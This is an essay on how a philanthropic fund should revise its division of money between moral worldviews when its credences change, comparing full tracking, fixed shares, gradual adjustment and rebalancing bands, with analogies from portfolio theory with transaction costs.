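# Revising the division of resources between moral worldviews as credences change

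## Dividing a budget by credence, and what can change afterwards

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, such as whether animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, or whether future people have claims on people alive now. It differs from uncertainty about facts, such as how many deaths a bed net prevents, because a person could settle every relevant factual question and still not know which moral theory is right. Philosophers describe moral uncertainty using credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who leans towards one theory might have a credence of 0.7 in it and 0.3 in its rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* dates sustained interest in the problem to about 2000, although Jesuit and Jansenist theologians argued over a version of it in the seventeenth century.

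Someone with money to give away can divide it among moral outlooks in proportion to how credible she finds each one, an option that many moral choices don't offer. Her credences may later change as she meets new arguments or thinks harder about old ones. She then has to decide whether to adjust the shares to match, leave them as they were, or shift them slowly. Philosophers have written a good deal about the initial division but much less about revising it.

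Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, gives a simple example of the initial division. An investment banker, J, plans to donate most of her lifetime earnings. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of the money, and 0.4 in one on which the best use is fighting climate change to benefit future generations. The two theories agree about everything else in her life, and J knows exactly what each donation would achieve, so her only uncertainty is moral.

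Real donors rarely face a choice as simple as J's. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used the word "worldview" for what they are torn between. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. It combines moral assumptions with empirical ones and with assumptions about method, such as how far to trust a rough calculation. J's two theories are worldviews that contain only the moral assumptions.

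### Expected choiceworthiness

The best-known answer to J's problem adapts the standard treatment of risk instead of dividing her money. In that treatment, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Here, theories take the place of outcomes. An act's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for doing it if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by the agent's credence in each. On this view, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

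Lloyd works through the sums for J. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar to the favoured cause does five times as much good as a dollar to the other, and that a unit of good means the same on both. If J gives *h* per cent of her money to global health and the rest to future generations, then:

- choiceworthiness on the health theory is 5*h* + (100 − *h*) = 100 + 4*h*;
- choiceworthiness on the future theory is *h* + 5(100 − *h*) = 500 − 4*h*;
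- expected choiceworthiness is 0.6(100 + 4*h*) + 0.4(500 − 4*h*) = 260 + 0.8*h*.

The total rises with *h*, so the whole budget goes to health, which scores 340 compared with 308 for a 60/40 split. If J's credence in the health theory is *c*, the slope of that last line is 8*c* − 4, which changes sign at *c* = 0.5. J's credence could therefore fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the split, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would move the whole budget away from health.

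Stakes can matter more than credence. If each unit of good on the future theory counts *k* times as much as a unit on the health theory, all of J's money goes to the future theory once *k* exceeds 99, even if she is 99 per cent sure of the health theory. Karnofsky's figures from 2016 show that ratios this large occur in practice. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that saving one year of human life through malaria nets cost about $100. Campaigns to get companies to stop caging hens spared over 200 hens per dollar, which Karnofsky roughly converted to 100 hen-years per dollar. If a hen-year is worth as much as a human year, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and a donor with even a 1 per cent credence in that valuation would do best, in expectation, to give everything to the campaigns.

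Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many find it hard to accept. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone with almost no credence in that theory might still have to arrange her life around it. But the example is not enough to refute fanaticism, because the Stanford Encyclopedia entry sets out serious arguments for it, and the usual ways of avoiding it have problems too. Ignoring small probabilities requires an arbitrary cut-off, and capping the total value at stake makes saving one more life count for less because others have already been saved.

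The other standard complaint is about the assumption that a unit of good means the same on both theories. The assumption may be harmless for J's two charities. It is much harder to believe when one theory absolutely forbids killing an innocent person and the other only adds up welfare, because nobody has found an agreed way to say how many lost lives equal one broken prohibition. Without a way to do this, the average to be maximised is undefined.

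### The proportional rule

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend the proportional rule, the alternative that J may have thought of first. Under this rule, if she has a credence of x per cent in a theory, she should use x per cent of her resources as that theory recommends. J therefore gives 60 per cent to global health and 40 per cent to future generations, and she can work out this split without an exchange rate between the theories.

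Part of the case for splitting rests on intuition. Kaczmarek and colleagues think that many people would split their donations in a case like this, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. However, intuitions about splitting deserve some suspicion. Lloyd notes that investors whose provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks, which looks like a mistake. Lloyd replies that the intuition about moral uncertainty, unlike the one about savings, survives reflection. But this is one philosopher's report of their own intuitions, so the case for splitting has to rest mostly on the structural arguments.

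Those arguments come from an economic model in which each theory has a representative who is certain the theory is true and who owns a part of the donor's money equal to the donor's credence in it. Representatives may spend their own money as they like or make deals with one another. Since ownership depends on credence alone, multiplying all of one theory's values by ten leaves its share unchanged, and a theory with a tiny credence controls only a tiny share, however enormous the stakes are according to it. In dividing a budget, the model departs from proportional shares only for Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one party better off by its own standards and none worse off. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Jane, a donor who splits her credence evenly between a theory on which creating happy people is good and a theory on which creating anyone is a grave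 wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two gifts cancel out and the result is worth 0 on each theory. If she gives everything to malaria nets, the result is worth 3 on each theory, so both representatives would agree to this.

The rule applies only to choices that can be divided. A bystander with a 10 per cent credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley must either push him or not. Kaczmarek and colleagues think that, even with money, the rule looks most attractive when the favoured projects do not interfere with one another and both theories treat the decision as important. A large grantmaking budget often comes close to meeting those conditions.

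Proportional shares depend on the assumption that each representative starts out owning a share. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) also model the uncertain agent as a set of bargainers, but they don't assume this initial ownership. They consider settling failed talks by a lottery, weighted by credence, in which the winning theory controls the entire decision. Lloyd applies this to J, supposing that the health theory is averse to risk and the future theory is not. The health theory's bargainer gives up money to avoid the chance of ending with nothing, so health receives only about half the budget despite a credence of 0.6. Bargaining alone therefore does not produce proportional shares. Someone who wants them has to hold that credence confers something like a property right, which raises the question of whether that right lapses once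 the credence is gone.

### The moral parliament and its elections

An older model gives looser support to proportional influence. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that an agent imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, trade support across issues and vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Bostrom suggested that a person with 10 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 90 per cent in egoism might live selfishly but donate some of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up nearly everything else to get that. He called the model a kind of metaphor and admitted that it left much open.

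In Newberry and Ord's more detailed version, delegates believe when they negotiate that a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the ballots. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes wins, and the delegates never learn this. A theory cannot gain seats by attaching huge stakes to every issue, but its delegates can concentrate their bargaining on the issues that matter most to it.

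Newberry and Ord take the agent's credences as given, as other treatments of the problem do. This lets them set aside, to some extent, the question of when "moral elections are held", because in their account the parliament is already in session whenever a decision comes up. The omission does little harm in their main example, in which a woman chooses between pork pie, clams and lentil curry for one dinner, but it matters a great deal to a foundation that hires staff and makes commitments over many years. Newberry and Ord list when to convene the parliament and when to repeal its policies among the questions still to answer. Unlike these treatments, Lloyd considers credences that change, and holds that the agent's present credences should govern.

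### Three things that can change

Suppose a fund spends $100 million a year for five years and divides it between two worldviews, A and B. Its credence in A is 0.6 in years 1 and 2. Before year 3, the fund encounters arguments it finds convincing, and its credence in A drops to 0.3, where it stays through year 5. Its credence in B is the remainder, so it rises from 0.4 to 0.7. In the first two years, the proportional rule gives A $60 million a year and B $40 million. If the fund reapplies the rule in year 3, A gets $30 million and B gets $70 million.

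A's funding could fall even if the fund's credences did not change. Suppose the fund's credence in A had stayed at 0.6 but its budget had halved. A would again have received $30 million, this time alongside $20 million for B. Someone who looked only at A's grants could not tell this cut from one caused by a change in credence. Budget size can also affect whether a donor should divide her money at all. Karnofsky thought diversification made sense for relatively large funders, but not for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

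Opportunities can change too. Another donor might pay for the best projects in A's field, so that the fund's next dollar there does half as much good by A's own standards. Under the proportional rule, A's share stays the same, though A's representative might now want to make a deal with B's, perhaps giving up some money this year in return for more later. A fund that maximises expected value would instead shift money towards B directly. Karnofsky's argument from diminishing returns also relies on maximising expected value. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and ten times the money in any one of them achieves only twice as much. Spreading the budget evenly then yields 14 units of good, while spending it all on the best worldview yields 10. The case for splitting the budget depends entirely on how fast returns fall.

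Large funders tend to divide their money both because they find several worldviews credible and because returns diminish. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes shares that generally depend on how credible each worldview seems, without a precise formula, and gives diminishing returns as a separate, practical reason to spread money. When such a funder moves money, the new allocation alone does not show whether its credences or its opportunities changed.

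Even the funder may struggle to tell a change in opportunities from a change in credence, since worldviews contain empirical assumptions. One rough test is to imagine someone wholly committed to the worldview. News concerns opportunities if it would lead that person to expect less from each dollar, and credence if it makes the commitment look less reasonable. Learning that a cage-free campaign spares 20 hens per dollar rather than 200 is news about opportunities, whereas a strong argument that hens have little moral standing should lower a donor's credence in the worldview that favours them. Some news affects both. Evidence that forecasts about the distant future almost always fail would reduce the expected return on long-term projects and weaken the case for organising one's giving around the distant future. In the example of A and B, opportunities and budget stay constant for all five years,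 so the fall in credence from 0.6 to 0.3 is the only possible reason for the fund to move A's money.

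## Rules for revising shares: follow every update, hold still, or move slowly

When the fund's credence in A falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the fund can cut A's share of the budget at once, cut it gradually or leave it unchanged. Here cₜ is the fund's credence in A in year t, and wₜ is A's share of that year's budget, with the remainder going to B. The fund starts with c₀ = w₀ = 0.6.

### Four rules

- Full tracking: wₜ = cₜ. The fund reapplies the proportional rule after every update.
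- Fixed shares: wₜ = c₀. The fund sets the shares once and ignores its later credences.
- Gradual adjustment: wₜ = (1 − k)wₜ₋₁ + kcₜ, where k lies between 0 and 1. Each year the fund closes a fraction k of the gap between last year's share and its current credence.
- Rebalancing band: wₜ = wₜ₋₁ as long as cₜ is within a distance b of wₜ₋₁. If the gap is larger, the fund moves the share just far enough to shrink it to b. A share that is too high drops to cₜ + b, and one that is too low rises to cₜ − b.

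With k = 0.5 and b = 0.1, A receives the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tracking | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 210 |
| Fixed shares | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Gradual adjustment | 60 | 60 | 45 | 37.5 | 33.75 | 236.25 |
| Rebalancing band | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 240 |

Full tracking (k = 1) and fixed shares (k = 0) are the extreme cases of gradual adjustment. For values in between, the share is a weighted average of the fund's past and present credences, and the weight on each old credence is multiplied by 1 − k every year. Half the gap between the share and the current credence closes in one year with k = 0.5 and in about three years with k = 0.2.

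Gradual adjustment and the band give A similar totals over five years, but the totals would diverge later. If the credence stayed at 0.3 permanently, the extra money A receives compared with full tracking would total less than $4 million over all the years after year 5 under gradual adjustment. Under the band, it would be $10 million every year, because a gap of 0.1 never triggers a move. A different kind of band avoids this by moving the share all the way to the current credence whenever the gap exceeds b. In this example, it would give A $210 million, the same as full tracking.

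The comparison changes if the drop in year 3 is temporary and the credence returns to 0.6 in year 4. Full tracking cuts A's annual budget by $30 million and restores it a year later. Gradual adjustment cuts it by $15 million and has restored three-quarters of that by year 5. In year 3 the fund can't know whether the drop will last, so its choice of rule depends partly on how far it should trust a new credence.

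### Noise in the recorded credence

An agent is coherent if its credences obey the laws of probability and it responds to evidence as those laws require. A coherent agent never expects its credence to rise or fall on average. Suppose the fund plans to study new arguments in year 2 and sees a one-in-three chance that they will lower its credence in A from 0.6 to 0.3. In the other two-thirds of cases, the arguments must then raise it to 0.75 on average, because ⅓ × 0.3 + ⅔ × 0.75 = 0.6. If the fund instead expected its credence to stay at 0.6 in those cases, its expected future credence would be 0.5, and it should already hold 0.5.

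A coherent agent may still think one direction of change is more likely than the other. In the example, a rise is twice as likely as a fall, but the fall would be twice as big, so the expected change is zero. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

A coherent fund therefore gains nothing by waiting to see whether an update lasts. Its new credence of 0.3 already allows for the chance that someone will find a good reply to the arguments, and 0.3 is its best forecast of its credence five years later. If moving money were free, such a fund would have no reason to adjust gradually.

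Real funds probably fall short of this. For example, the staff's credence in A might jump after each annual conference and return to normal by spring. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the reversal, so the figure recorded after the conference includes noise, meaning something besides the staff's considered view. The noise could come from how someone worded a question, who was in the room, or which book people had just read.

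Stated credences are likely to contain a lot of noise. Karnofsky's 2018 update on dividing Open Philanthropy's money described a process in which interested staff would write down their own values for parameters such as credences, and a summary would report the medians. The update also mentioned an in-house investigation into which animals matter morally. The investigator had so little to go on that he wouldn't publish even his roughest guesses about how much different species count. If a specialist can't name a number after a long investigation, the number that ends up in a spreadsheet could easily have been ten points higher or lower.

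A fund could check its own records for noise, because coherence limits how much a credence should swing. It would square each year's change in credence and add up the squares. For a coherent agent the changes are uncorrelated, so the expected total equals the variance of the final credence. The final credence lies between 0 and 1 and its mean is the starting credence c, so its variance cannot exceed c(1 − c), which is 0.24 when c is 0.6. A single fall of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the total. A fund that swung between 0.6 and 0.3 every year for ten years would reach 0.9, nearly four times the limit. The limit applies to the average over possible histories, so a coherent fund could exceed it by bad luck, but noise would be the more likely explanation.

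Noise gives gradual adjustment its best justification. Suppose the true credence takes random steps from year to year, and each recorded figure equals the true credence plus an independent error. The estimate with the smallest average squared error then has the same form as the gradual rule, and engineers know it as a Kalman filter. If q is the variance of the true yearly steps divided by the variance of the errors, the best k in the long run is (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2. When steps and errors are typically the same size, q = 1 and k is about 0.62. When errors are typically twice as large as steps, q = ¼ and k is about 0.39. The value of 0.5 used above suits a fund whose errors have twice the variance of its real changes of mind. (Credences can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so the model works poorly near the ends.)

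Fixed shares are a poor response to noise in credence estimates, even when the true credence never changes, because they depend entirely on the first estimate. That estimate is as noisy as any other, and an average of all the estimates would be more accurate.

The formula for k uses only the recorded numbers, but a fund usually knows more than that. If it can name the argument that changed its mind, and still finds that argument convincing three months later, it has good evidence that the change is real and should respond faster than the formula implies. If nobody can explain why the median fell, the fund should respond more slowly.

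I think this lesson applies to moral credences only in a weaker form. A coherent agent has already thought through everything that follows from what it knows, but new moral arguments mostly bring out implications that nobody had noticed, and the fund can't assign probabilities in advance to arguments it hasn't thought of. Still, someone who can already tell which way further reflection will push her has some reason to move that way now. One option in Karnofsky's 2018 proposal comes close to building this in. It would match each worldview's funding to the chance that a person would accept it after extensive reflection, and that probability should already include any shift the fund can foresee. The exception is a change of mind that the fund expects to be a mistake. If it foresees that a charismatic speaker will win it over with bad arguments, it should plan to discount that update when it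 comes.

### Switching costs and the no-trade band

Even if a fund's credences contained no noise, it might not want its shares to follow them exactly, because moving money is disruptive. When a programme shrinks, specialists leave, relationships with grantees lapse and knowledge goes to waste. The fund may also break promises or leave projects unfinished.

Financial economists have solved a similar problem, in which an investor wants to keep 60 per cent of her wealth in stocks and the rest in a safe account. Her actual proportion drifts as share prices move. If trading were free, she would correct it continuously. Davis and Norman (1990) instead assumed that every transaction costs a fixed percentage of the amount moved. The best policy is then to do nothing while the proportion is inside a band around the target, and to trade at the edge only enough to avoid leaving the band.

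Leland (1999) explains in *Optimal Portfolio Management with Transactions Costs and Capital Gains Taxes* that small gaps aren't worth closing because the loss from missing the target is roughly U-shaped and flat at the bottom. Suppose a gap of g percentage points causes a loss of g² units a year. Closing the gap from 10 points to 9 saves 19 units, while closing it from 2 points to 1 saves only 3. The trading cost is the same for each point. Once the gap is small enough, closing another point saves less than the trade costs, and that gap marks the edge of the band within which it is better not to trade.

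Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner (2016), in *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs*, give a short argument for how wide the band should be. Let Δ be its width and λ the cost per dollar traded. Trading costs come to about C₂λ/Δ, since a narrower band makes the investor trade more often, and drifting from the target loses her about C₁Δ², where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The total is smallest when Δ³ = C₂λ/(2C₁), so the best width grows with the cube root of λ, and doubling λ widens the band by only about 26 per cent.

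Bands can nevertheless be surprisingly wide. With a 60 per cent target and a trading cost of 1 per cent, Leland's investor should not trade while stocks make up between 51.3 and 66.9 per cent of her portfolio. At a cost of 10 per cent, the range is 38.1 to 77.5 per cent. Drifting this far does her little harm. Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe (2012), in *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs*, credit Constantinides (1986), in *Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs*, with the finding that small departures from the ideal mix do little harm and a wide band avoids most of the trading.

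The best rule depends on what kind of cost the investor faces. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues compare three:

- If the cost is proportional to the amount traded, she moves only to the edge of the band.
- If each trade costs a flat fee whatever its size, she waits until she reaches the edge and then goes all the way back to the target.
- If the cost grows with the square of the trading speed, she has no band and moves towards the target at a steady, finite pace.

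*Optimal Trading with Linear and (small) Non-Linear Costs* (2015) notes that, with quadratic costs, an investor's position is an exponential moving average of the signal she follows. This is the gradual adjustment rule without noise. In a version of the model in *Optimal Trading Filters and the Value of Predictive Signals* (2026), the speed of adjustment is the square root of the ratio of the penalty for holding the wrong position to the cost of trading, so making trades four times as costly halves the speed. If the investor expects the signal to fade, she should also aim for a smaller position than the signal currently implies. If it fades as fast as she adjusts, she should aim for half the implied position. A coherent fund needs no such reduction, because it doesn't expect its credence to fade.

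A grantmaker probably faces all three kinds of cost. Replacing malaria specialists with biosecurity specialists has a large fixed cost. Winding down grants costs something for each dollar withdrawn. Cutting quickly also does more damage, since staff turnover and expiring grants can absorb a 10 per cent cut more easily than a 50 per cent one. Together, these costs suggest a mixed rule, in which the fund ignores small gaps and closes large ones over a few years.

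### Where the comparison with investing fails

In Leland's model, the target stays fixed while price changes move the investor's holdings away from it. The fund's shares stay where it set them while the target moves, so the finding that wide bands cost little is less reassuring for the fund. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues study an investor whose best mix keeps changing because expected returns change. Her band is still wide, and she still trades much less than she would if trading were free, but she loses far more than an investor whose expected returns are constant, because she keeps missing chances to respond to new conditions.

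The band should also be wider when the target fluctuates wildly, according to *The General Structure of Optimal Investment and Consumption with Small Transaction Costs* (2013). A fund that applied this to its raw credences would mistake noise for real changes in the target and set the band too wide. It would do better to smooth its credences first and then set the band based on the changes that remain.

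The cube-root result assumes constant small fluctuations, which repeatedly bring the investor back to the edge. Moral credences may behave differently, with long quiet periods and an occasional jump. Suppose that a gap of 0.1 costs the fund the equivalent of $1 million a year, and that this loss grows with the square of the gap. Suppose also that moving $1 million of annual budget costs $400,000 once, and that the credence will stay at 0.3 for the three remaining years. The fund should then cut A's share to about 0.37, because each further million moved would save less than $400,000. Doubling the switching cost doubles the gap the fund should leave, from about 0.07 to 0.13. At the original switching cost but with only one year left, the gap should be 0.2, since the fund would have less time to benefit from the move.

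The usual argument for a band depends on the loss curve being flat near the best split. The curve is flat there if the fund divides its money to maximise expected value under diminishing returns, because the last dollar does about as much good on either side. The proportional rule has a different basis. If a credence of 0.7 gives B's representative something like a property right to 70 per cent of the budget, every dollar wrongly left with A costs B a full dollar. The curve then has no flat part, and the argument for a band fails.

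Switching costs still matter on the property view, but the question becomes how much waste is acceptable in returning money to its owner. With the costs just given, moving $1 million of annual budget would bring B $3 million over three years and use up $400,000. B's representative would accept that, while A's would oppose any move. Portfolio theory can't settle the dispute, because its investor is a single person who pays all the costs and receives all the gains.

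### Karnofsky on smoothing and inertia

Karnofsky came to favour inertia on practical grounds. In the "Smoothing and inertia" section of the 2018 update, he reported that fairly stable budgets from year to year had helped specialist staff to plan and had spared Open Philanthropy from comparing every grant with every alternative in other fields. Such comparisons are hard because the person who understands a grant rarely understands the alternatives. He added that philanthropy works best over long periods, when a funder can use knowledge and relationships built over years.

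He expected that the organisation would therefore tend to stay in a cause long enough to have a significant impact and judge the work fairly, even if another cause looked slightly better in the abstract. It would make a rough guess at the right allocation and stick with the resulting plans for a significant time between reviews. It might phase in major budget changes, especially cuts, over several years.

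The first of these habits works like a band and the last like gradual adjustment. Karnofsky gave no values for b or k, and he was writing about causes, such as criminal justice reform, rather than whole worldviews. His reasons concern switching costs and the difficulty of comparing grants, not noise, so they would apply even to a funder that was completely sure of its credences.

Leland's results suggest that a funder should check its credences often and act only on large gaps, instead of checking rarely and resetting everything. An investor who resets her holdings to the target about three times a year trades 6.36 per cent of her portfolio annually. If she trades only when her holdings leave a band around the target, she can stay equally close to it on average while trading 3.24 per cent. However, an investor can check her portfolio easily, whereas a serious review of moral credences takes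 a lot of staff time. Periodic reviews may therefore be sensible if the funder can hold an extra one when something important changes.

Leland also finds that a high cost of selling should make an investor slower to buy, because she may later have to sell what she buys. Take an investor who pays 10 per cent to sell and 1 per cent to buy, and who cares more than the earlier one about staying near her target of 60 per cent in stocks. She should let her stocks fall to 53.4 per cent before buying more, compared with 56.2 per cent if both costs were 1 per cent. This bears on Karnofsky's special concern for cuts, since a funder that finds programmes painful to cut should similarly be slower to expand them.

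### Does inertia protect mistakes?

One objection to slow rules is that they let old errors keep affecting how money is divided. Suppose the fund should never have had a credence of 0.6 in A, and the arguments it met before year 3 exposed the mistake. Compared with full tracking, B loses about $26 million under gradual adjustment, $30 million under the band and $90 million under fixed shares. The influence of past credences on current shares is also hard to justify. A fund founded in year 3 with the same credences would give A $30 million a year, while the old fund with a band gives it $40 million.

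Defenders of bands can reply that a band delays small corrections but not large ones. After every review, the gap between share and credence is at most b. With b = 0.1, a fall in credence from 0.6 to 0.52 changes nothing, but a fall to 0.05 cuts the share to 0.15 in the same year. Gradual adjustment does not cap the gap in this way. With k = 0.5, the same fall to 0.05 leaves A with a share of 0.325 in the first year, more than six times its credence. The reply therefore supports bands but does little to support slow adjustment in general.

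It also depends on measuring the gap from the current share. Suppose the fund instead compared each new credence with the previous year's and ignored changes of less than 0.1. Its credence could fall by 0.05 a year from 0.6 to 0.3, and the fund would never move any money. If the fund measured the gap from the current share, the same decline would trigger a first cut in its third year.

Karnofsky can use the reply only in part. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would wind down areas for which it no longer saw any strong justification, so a cause that had lost its case entirely would not keep its funding through inertia. But he recommended smoothing major changes in particular, including the large corrections that a band would make at once. A slow cut is defensible only if a fast one would waste more, for example by forcing good grantees to close before they could find other donors. That would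 justify a delay only for as long as the grantees need.

Bands also introduce a bias. After a fall in credence, the share stops at the upper edge of the band, so the remaining error always favours the worldview that is losing support. Unlike noise, which would push the share too high in some years and too low in others, this error stays on the same side until the credence moves again. The fund could remove it with an occasional full reset, though this would require some extra switching. The fund would also need to choose b carefully, because the staff who run A's programmes know most about the cost of cutting them but have an interest in a high estimate, and because anyone could see from a published band how far a recorded credence must move before money follows.

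## Money already spent and projects under way

Every rule discussed so far divides one year's budget at a time. A fund could instead apply its credence to everything it will ever spend. The fund in the running example spends $500 million over five years, so if its credence in A falls to 0.3, A's lifetime total would be $150 million. A received $120 million in the first two years, which leaves $30 million, or $10 million a year for the remaining three years. Dividing each new budget separately would give A $30 million a year.

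If the credence in A had fallen to 0.2, A's lifetime total should have been $100 million, and A would owe $20 million. A's grantees have already spent the money on salaries and supplies, so nobody can collect the debt. Even if the fund gave B all of the remaining $300 million, B would end up $20 million short of its share.

The proportional rule is compatible with both methods. J, the banker, was dividing her lifetime earnings, which suggests applying the rule to a lifetime total, but foundations usually set budgets by the year. B ends with $350 million under the lifetime method and $290 million under annual full tracking, so B's representative would prefer the lifetime method. The representative can reasonably argue that, given the fund's current credences, B should have had 70 per cent from the beginning.

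A drawback of the lifetime method is that it magnifies changes in credence. If T is the lifetime budget, S the amount A has already received, R the money that remains and c the current credence in A, then A's share of the remaining money is (cT − S)/R. At the start of year 3 this is (500c − 120)/300, so a fall in credence from 0.6 to 0.3 cuts A's share from 0.6 to 0.1. Later changes have larger effects. If A had received $60 million a year for four years, it would get nothing in year 5 at any credence below 0.48, and the whole budget at any credence above 0.68. An error of 0.1 in the recorded credence could then move half of that year's budget.

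The fund would also have to know its lifetime budget in advance. Suppose a market crash halved the $300 million still to come. The lifetime budget would drop to $350 million, and A's share, at a credence of 0.3, would drop to $105 million. A would go from $30 million in credit to $15 million in debt, even though no credences had changed.

### Lloyd's answer

In section 3.9 of the property rights paper, Lloyd in effect supports the annual method, though indirectly. The agent goes back over every choice she has faced, including the present one. She imagines that at each choice every theory owned a share equal to her present credence in it, and that the theories' representatives had her present evidence. She works out how they would have spent, traded and made deals, and then does what the model prescribes for the present choice. She therefore acts as if she had always believed what she believes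 now. On this approach, the fund should give A $30 million in year 3, as it would if its credence in A had always been 0.3.

Lloyd's reason is that the "dead hand" of past credences should not govern an agent whose credences have changed. Suppose a deal gave one theory fewer resources early in return for more later, and in the meantime the agent moved most of her credence in that theory to a third one. Lloyd thinks the first theory's claim should shrink accordingly, because an agent who has largely rejected a theory should not let it direct much of her behaviour. Lloyd treats factual evidence in the same way, so old deals count only on the terms the theories would have agreed to given what the agent knows today.

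This does not answer B's complaint. In Lloyd's model, B owned 70 per cent of the budget in years 1 and 2, but it received 40 per cent, and nobody makes up the difference. Lloyd considers a related case in which an agent failed to buy something she should have bought earlier. He concludes that she deserves reproach, but that her failure does not change what she should buy today. The fund does not deserve even reproach, since it followed the credences it had.

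The best reply to B seems to be that if 0.6 was a reasonable credence in A in year 1, the fund divided its money correctly that year, and B has no loss to be compensated for. Similarly, a political party that loses half its seats at an election does not forfeit more because it used to hold so many. The reply is weaker if the old credence was a mistake that the fund should have spotted at the time. Even then, the lifetime method would correct the mistake by giving A a third of what its present credence warrants, so the old credence would distort today's budget in the opposite direction.

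### Worldviews that save

Annual accounting is simple when a fund spends its whole budget every year. But suppose A's representative saved $40 million of its first $120 million to wait for better projects. If the fund re-divides everything it holds in year 3, A keeps only $12 million of those savings and B gets the other $28 million, so A would have done better to spend the money at once.

Lloyd posted a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter objected that if shares of resources always follow credences, theories that save must give wealth to theories that spend. A theory that borrows could also pass part of its debt to the others, the commenter argued. The commenter suggested several alternatives and found fault with each.

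An example with three worldviews, P, Q and R, shows the difficulties. Together they hold $100 million. The agent's credence in P rises from 0.2 to 0.4, her credence in Q falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and her credence in R stays at 0.2. Q has little money left because it has been spending quickly.

| Method | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings before the update | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Reset to current credences | 40 | 40 | 20 |
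| Rescale, then renormalise | 73.3 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Add the change in credence | 75 | −5 | 30 |

Resetting gives perverse results here, because P loses $15 million as it becomes more credible and Q gains $25 million as it becomes less credible.

The second method multiplies each worldview's holdings by the ratio of its new credence to its old one. This gives 110, 10 and 30, which add up to 150, so the agent scales them down to total 100. R loses a third of its money in the scaling, even though its credence hasn't changed. The third method changes each worldview's share of the money by the change in its credence. R now keeps all its money, but Q goes into debt while the agent still has a credence of 0.4 in it.

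The commenter wanted any acceptable method to meet some minimum conditions. A worldview should lose nothing if its credence has not fallen. It should not end up with nothing, or in debt, if it had money before and the agent still finds it somewhat credible. Its money should change in the same direction as its credence, and by a comparable amount. One suggested fix was to stop Q's loss once its balance reaches zero, reduce P's gain to match, and average the result with the rescaled figures. With equal weights, that leaves P with 71.7, Q with 3.3 and R with 25, so R still loses money for no reason.

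Q could also give up the same fraction of its money as it lost of its credence. Q's credence fell by a third, so it gives $5 million to P, and the holdings become 60, 10 and 30. This meets the first two conditions, and the money at least moves in the right direction. But suppose the agent's doubts about Q prove temporary and her credences return to where they started. P's credence halves, so it gives Q half of its $60 million, and the holdings become 30, 40 and 30. P now has $25 million less than it had originally, even though the agent's credences are the same as before. Rescaling and adding would both have restored the original holdings.

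The commenter also proposed having the theories vote on the method in advance. They could vote as if they did not know their own credences or resources, to keep popular views from choosing a method that favors them. The proposal does not settle which method they would pick or whether the agent should keep to it later.

All the methods give the same answer if each worldview holds money exactly in proportion to its credence. A foundation that sets annual budgets and returns unspent money to a common pool can therefore mostly ignore the choice between them. If it lets programmes carry money forward, it should say in advance whether a change in credence can affect the money they have saved.

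### Equal credences, unequal totals

A second fund might have had a credence of 0.3 in A from the start. From year 3 it holds the same views as the running fund, and under annual full tracking each gives A $30 million a year. By the end of year 5, however, the running fund has given A $210 million and the second fund $150 million, because the total depends on how the credence changed over time as well as on its final value. Over the same five years, a fund whose credence fell from 0.6 to 0.3 after one year would have given A $180 million, and one whose credence fell after four years would have given $270 million.

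The lifetime method makes the two funds' totals equal but their current shares different. In year 3 the first fund would give A $10 million and the second $30 million, although their staff would answer every moral question alike. Because the funds divided their money differently in the first two years, either their totals or their current shares must differ. The lifetime method can equalise totals only if credences change early enough. After three years at $60 million, A would already have received $180 million, and no later budget could reduce that to $150 million.

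Unequal totals are easier to accept than unequal current shares. The totals result from decisions that nobody can now change, whereas the current share is still to be decided, and it is odd for two funders with the same beliefs and opportunities to decide it differently. But funders who have spent different amounts often won't have the same opportunities. The first fund has put twice as much into A's field by year 3, so it may have used up the best projects there or trained people who make new projects cheaper. A's representative should take these effects into account when spending A's share, because they change what the next dollar will do.

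### Finishing what the fund has started

The same reasoning applies to a half-finished project. The fund should use its current credences to compare the project's future benefits with its remaining costs, and ignore what it has already paid.

Suppose the fund began a $30 million vaccine trial on A's behalf in year 1. By year 3 the fund has spent $20 million on the trial and needs another $10 million to finish it. Let one unit be the good that $1 million normally does by a worldview's own standards, and assume for the moment that A's units and B's are worth the same. A completed trial is worth 45 units according to A and nothing according to B, and an unfinished trial is worth nothing according to either.

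- Finishing is worth 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 units in expectation.
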